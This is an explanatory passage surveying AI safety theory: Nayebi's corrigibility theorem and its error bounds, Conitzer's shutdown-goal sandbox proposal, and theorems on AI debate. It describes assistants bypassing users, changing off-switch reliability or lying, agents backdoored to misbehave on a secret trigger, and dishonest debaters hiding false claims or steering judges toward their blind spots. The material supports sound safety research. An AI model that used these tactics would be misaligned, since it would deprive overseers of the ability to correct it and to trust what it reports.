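Aran Nayebi's theorem does not need a specification of everything people want. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, aims only for corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. In the File Deletion Game, the best assistant sometimes bypasses a rational user because this raises the payoff they share. Nayebi removes this incentive by giving the assistant five separate scores:

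- **Deference:** +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
- **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the probability that the off-switch works.
- **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
- **Caution:** a penalty of up to 1 for changing what could be achieved afterwards.
- **Task:** the ordinary payoff.

The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of these scores. Suppose the task payoff lies between −5 and 5 and the smallest penalty for an incautious action is 0.5. Weights of 38, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then meet the theorem's conditions. Waiting instead of acting raises the weighted deference score from −38 to 38, a gain of 76. Acting could gain at most 44 from truthfulness, 21 from caution and 10 from the task, or 75 in total. The assistant therefore waits, whatever each side knows.

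This restores deference but can lower the human's payoff. In the File Deletion Game, always waiting lowers the average payoff from 1.75 to 1, unless the assistant can tell the user which type of code it has written. The loss can be larger when people make mistakes. For example, a self-driving car with these priorities would have to wait for a toddler's approval.

Nayebi also proved that a corrigible assistant can do more harm than good on average. Ruling this out requires the further assumptions that the human always switches the assistant off when its plan looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average.

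A real assistant would have to learn the five scores from data, so the scores would contain errors. Let m be the largest error in the weighted total, and p the amount by which the assistant's planning falls short of the best possible. The probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or takes an incautious action is at most C(p + 4m), where the constant C depends on how far the weights exceed the required minimum. With the weights above, C is about 3.1, so if p + 4m is 0.1, the bound is 31 percent.

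Larger weights reduce C but magnify the errors. With weights of 4,000, 3,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 1, an error of 0.01 in the deference score alone changes the total by 40, and the limit on the failure probability is about 43 percent. The paper's abstract mentions scores with a small mean squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation. Machine learning rarely provides such a limit, because a model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong on unusual inputs.

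The multi-step version of the theorem is much weaker. It requires that the assistant lose more by breaking a priority now than it could ever gain later. Its conditions can hold only if the assistant values each step less than a tenth as much as the one before, and so gives the future almost no weight. The upper bound on the failure probability includes a factor that grows more than tenfold with each extra step and exceeds a billion after ten. The guarantee that the human benefits holds only if every safe step yields the highest possible payoff and there are no errors. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for long tasks with learned scores.

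Nayebi also considers agents whose code an attacker has changed, and proves that no program can determine for every such agent whether it will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves if and only if some other program eventually stops. A perfect safety check could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Nayebi argues that a fast randomized check is possible for a limited number of steps, but random trials can easily miss a rare failure, such as an agent that misbehaves only when 100 random bits match a secret pattern.

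Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, explores a way to avoid relying on people to decide when to shut down an AI system. The AI's main goal would be to be shut down, and its secondary goal would be to be helpful. It would run in a deliberately weak sandbox (a restricted computing environment) with an off-switch just outside, and a much stronger sandbox would surround both. Any dangerous ability should also let the AI reach the switch. For example, an AI that gained free access to the web could shut itself down by visiting a particular website.

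Adding the goal works only if the designers have thought of every dangerous ability and the AI really pursues the goal, quickly and without side effects. Conitzer notes that even a proof that adding the goal is harmless must assume that people want every AI with such abilities shut down.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that when an answer is too hard for people to check directly, two AI systems should debate it in front of a human judge. Suppose one system claims that White can force a win from a certain position in a board game. That system plays White and the other plays Black until the game ends. The judge only has to look at the final position, while a full analysis would cover a vast number of games.

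Irving and colleagues used a similar argument to show that with perfect play, a judge with limited computing time could decide every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes all of NP. But perfect play can require unlimited computation. Later theorems relaxed this assumption:

| Year | What the honest debater needs | What the theorem assumes instead |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Unlimited computation | – |
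| 2023 | A feasible amount of computation | The answer comes from a step-by-step procedure of feasible length that the debaters can follow |
| 2025 | About as much computation as its opponent | The argument for the right answer is stable |

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved the 2023 result. In a simple case, one system writes out a calculation with a million steps. The other repeats the calculation and points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest system can win even against an opponent with far more computing power. However, AI systems often reach answers without any procedure that people could write down and check.

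If the debaters have to invent the argument themselves, a dishonest debater can hide its mistake. For example, it might falsely claim that a 600-digit number is prime, divide the possible factors into 100 ranges, and claim for each range that it contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, only the claim about the range containing the smaller prime is false. The honest debater can quickly determine that the number is not prime, but to identify which of the 100 claims is false, it would have to find the factor, which may be infeasible. The dishonest debater does not know which one is false either.

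*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) lets the opponent give a probability for each claim instead of choosing one claim. In this example, it could give each claim a 99 percent chance of being true. The first system then has to show where a probability is wrong, which it cannot do without finding the factor itself. The opponent therefore no longer loses just because it cannot find the mistake.

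The same rule can hurt an honest system that presents a correct argument. If the argument has 100 essential steps and the opponent gives each a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 percent if the errors are independent. The theorem therefore requires stable arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of the steps are slightly wrong. Not every correct argument is stable, and people may be unable to tell in advance which questions have stable arguments.

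All these results also depend on the judge answering the final small question correctly. Like an attacker in cryptography, a dishonest debater can choose its inputs, so it would steer the debate towards the questions the judge gets wrong, even if those are only 5 percent of such questions.
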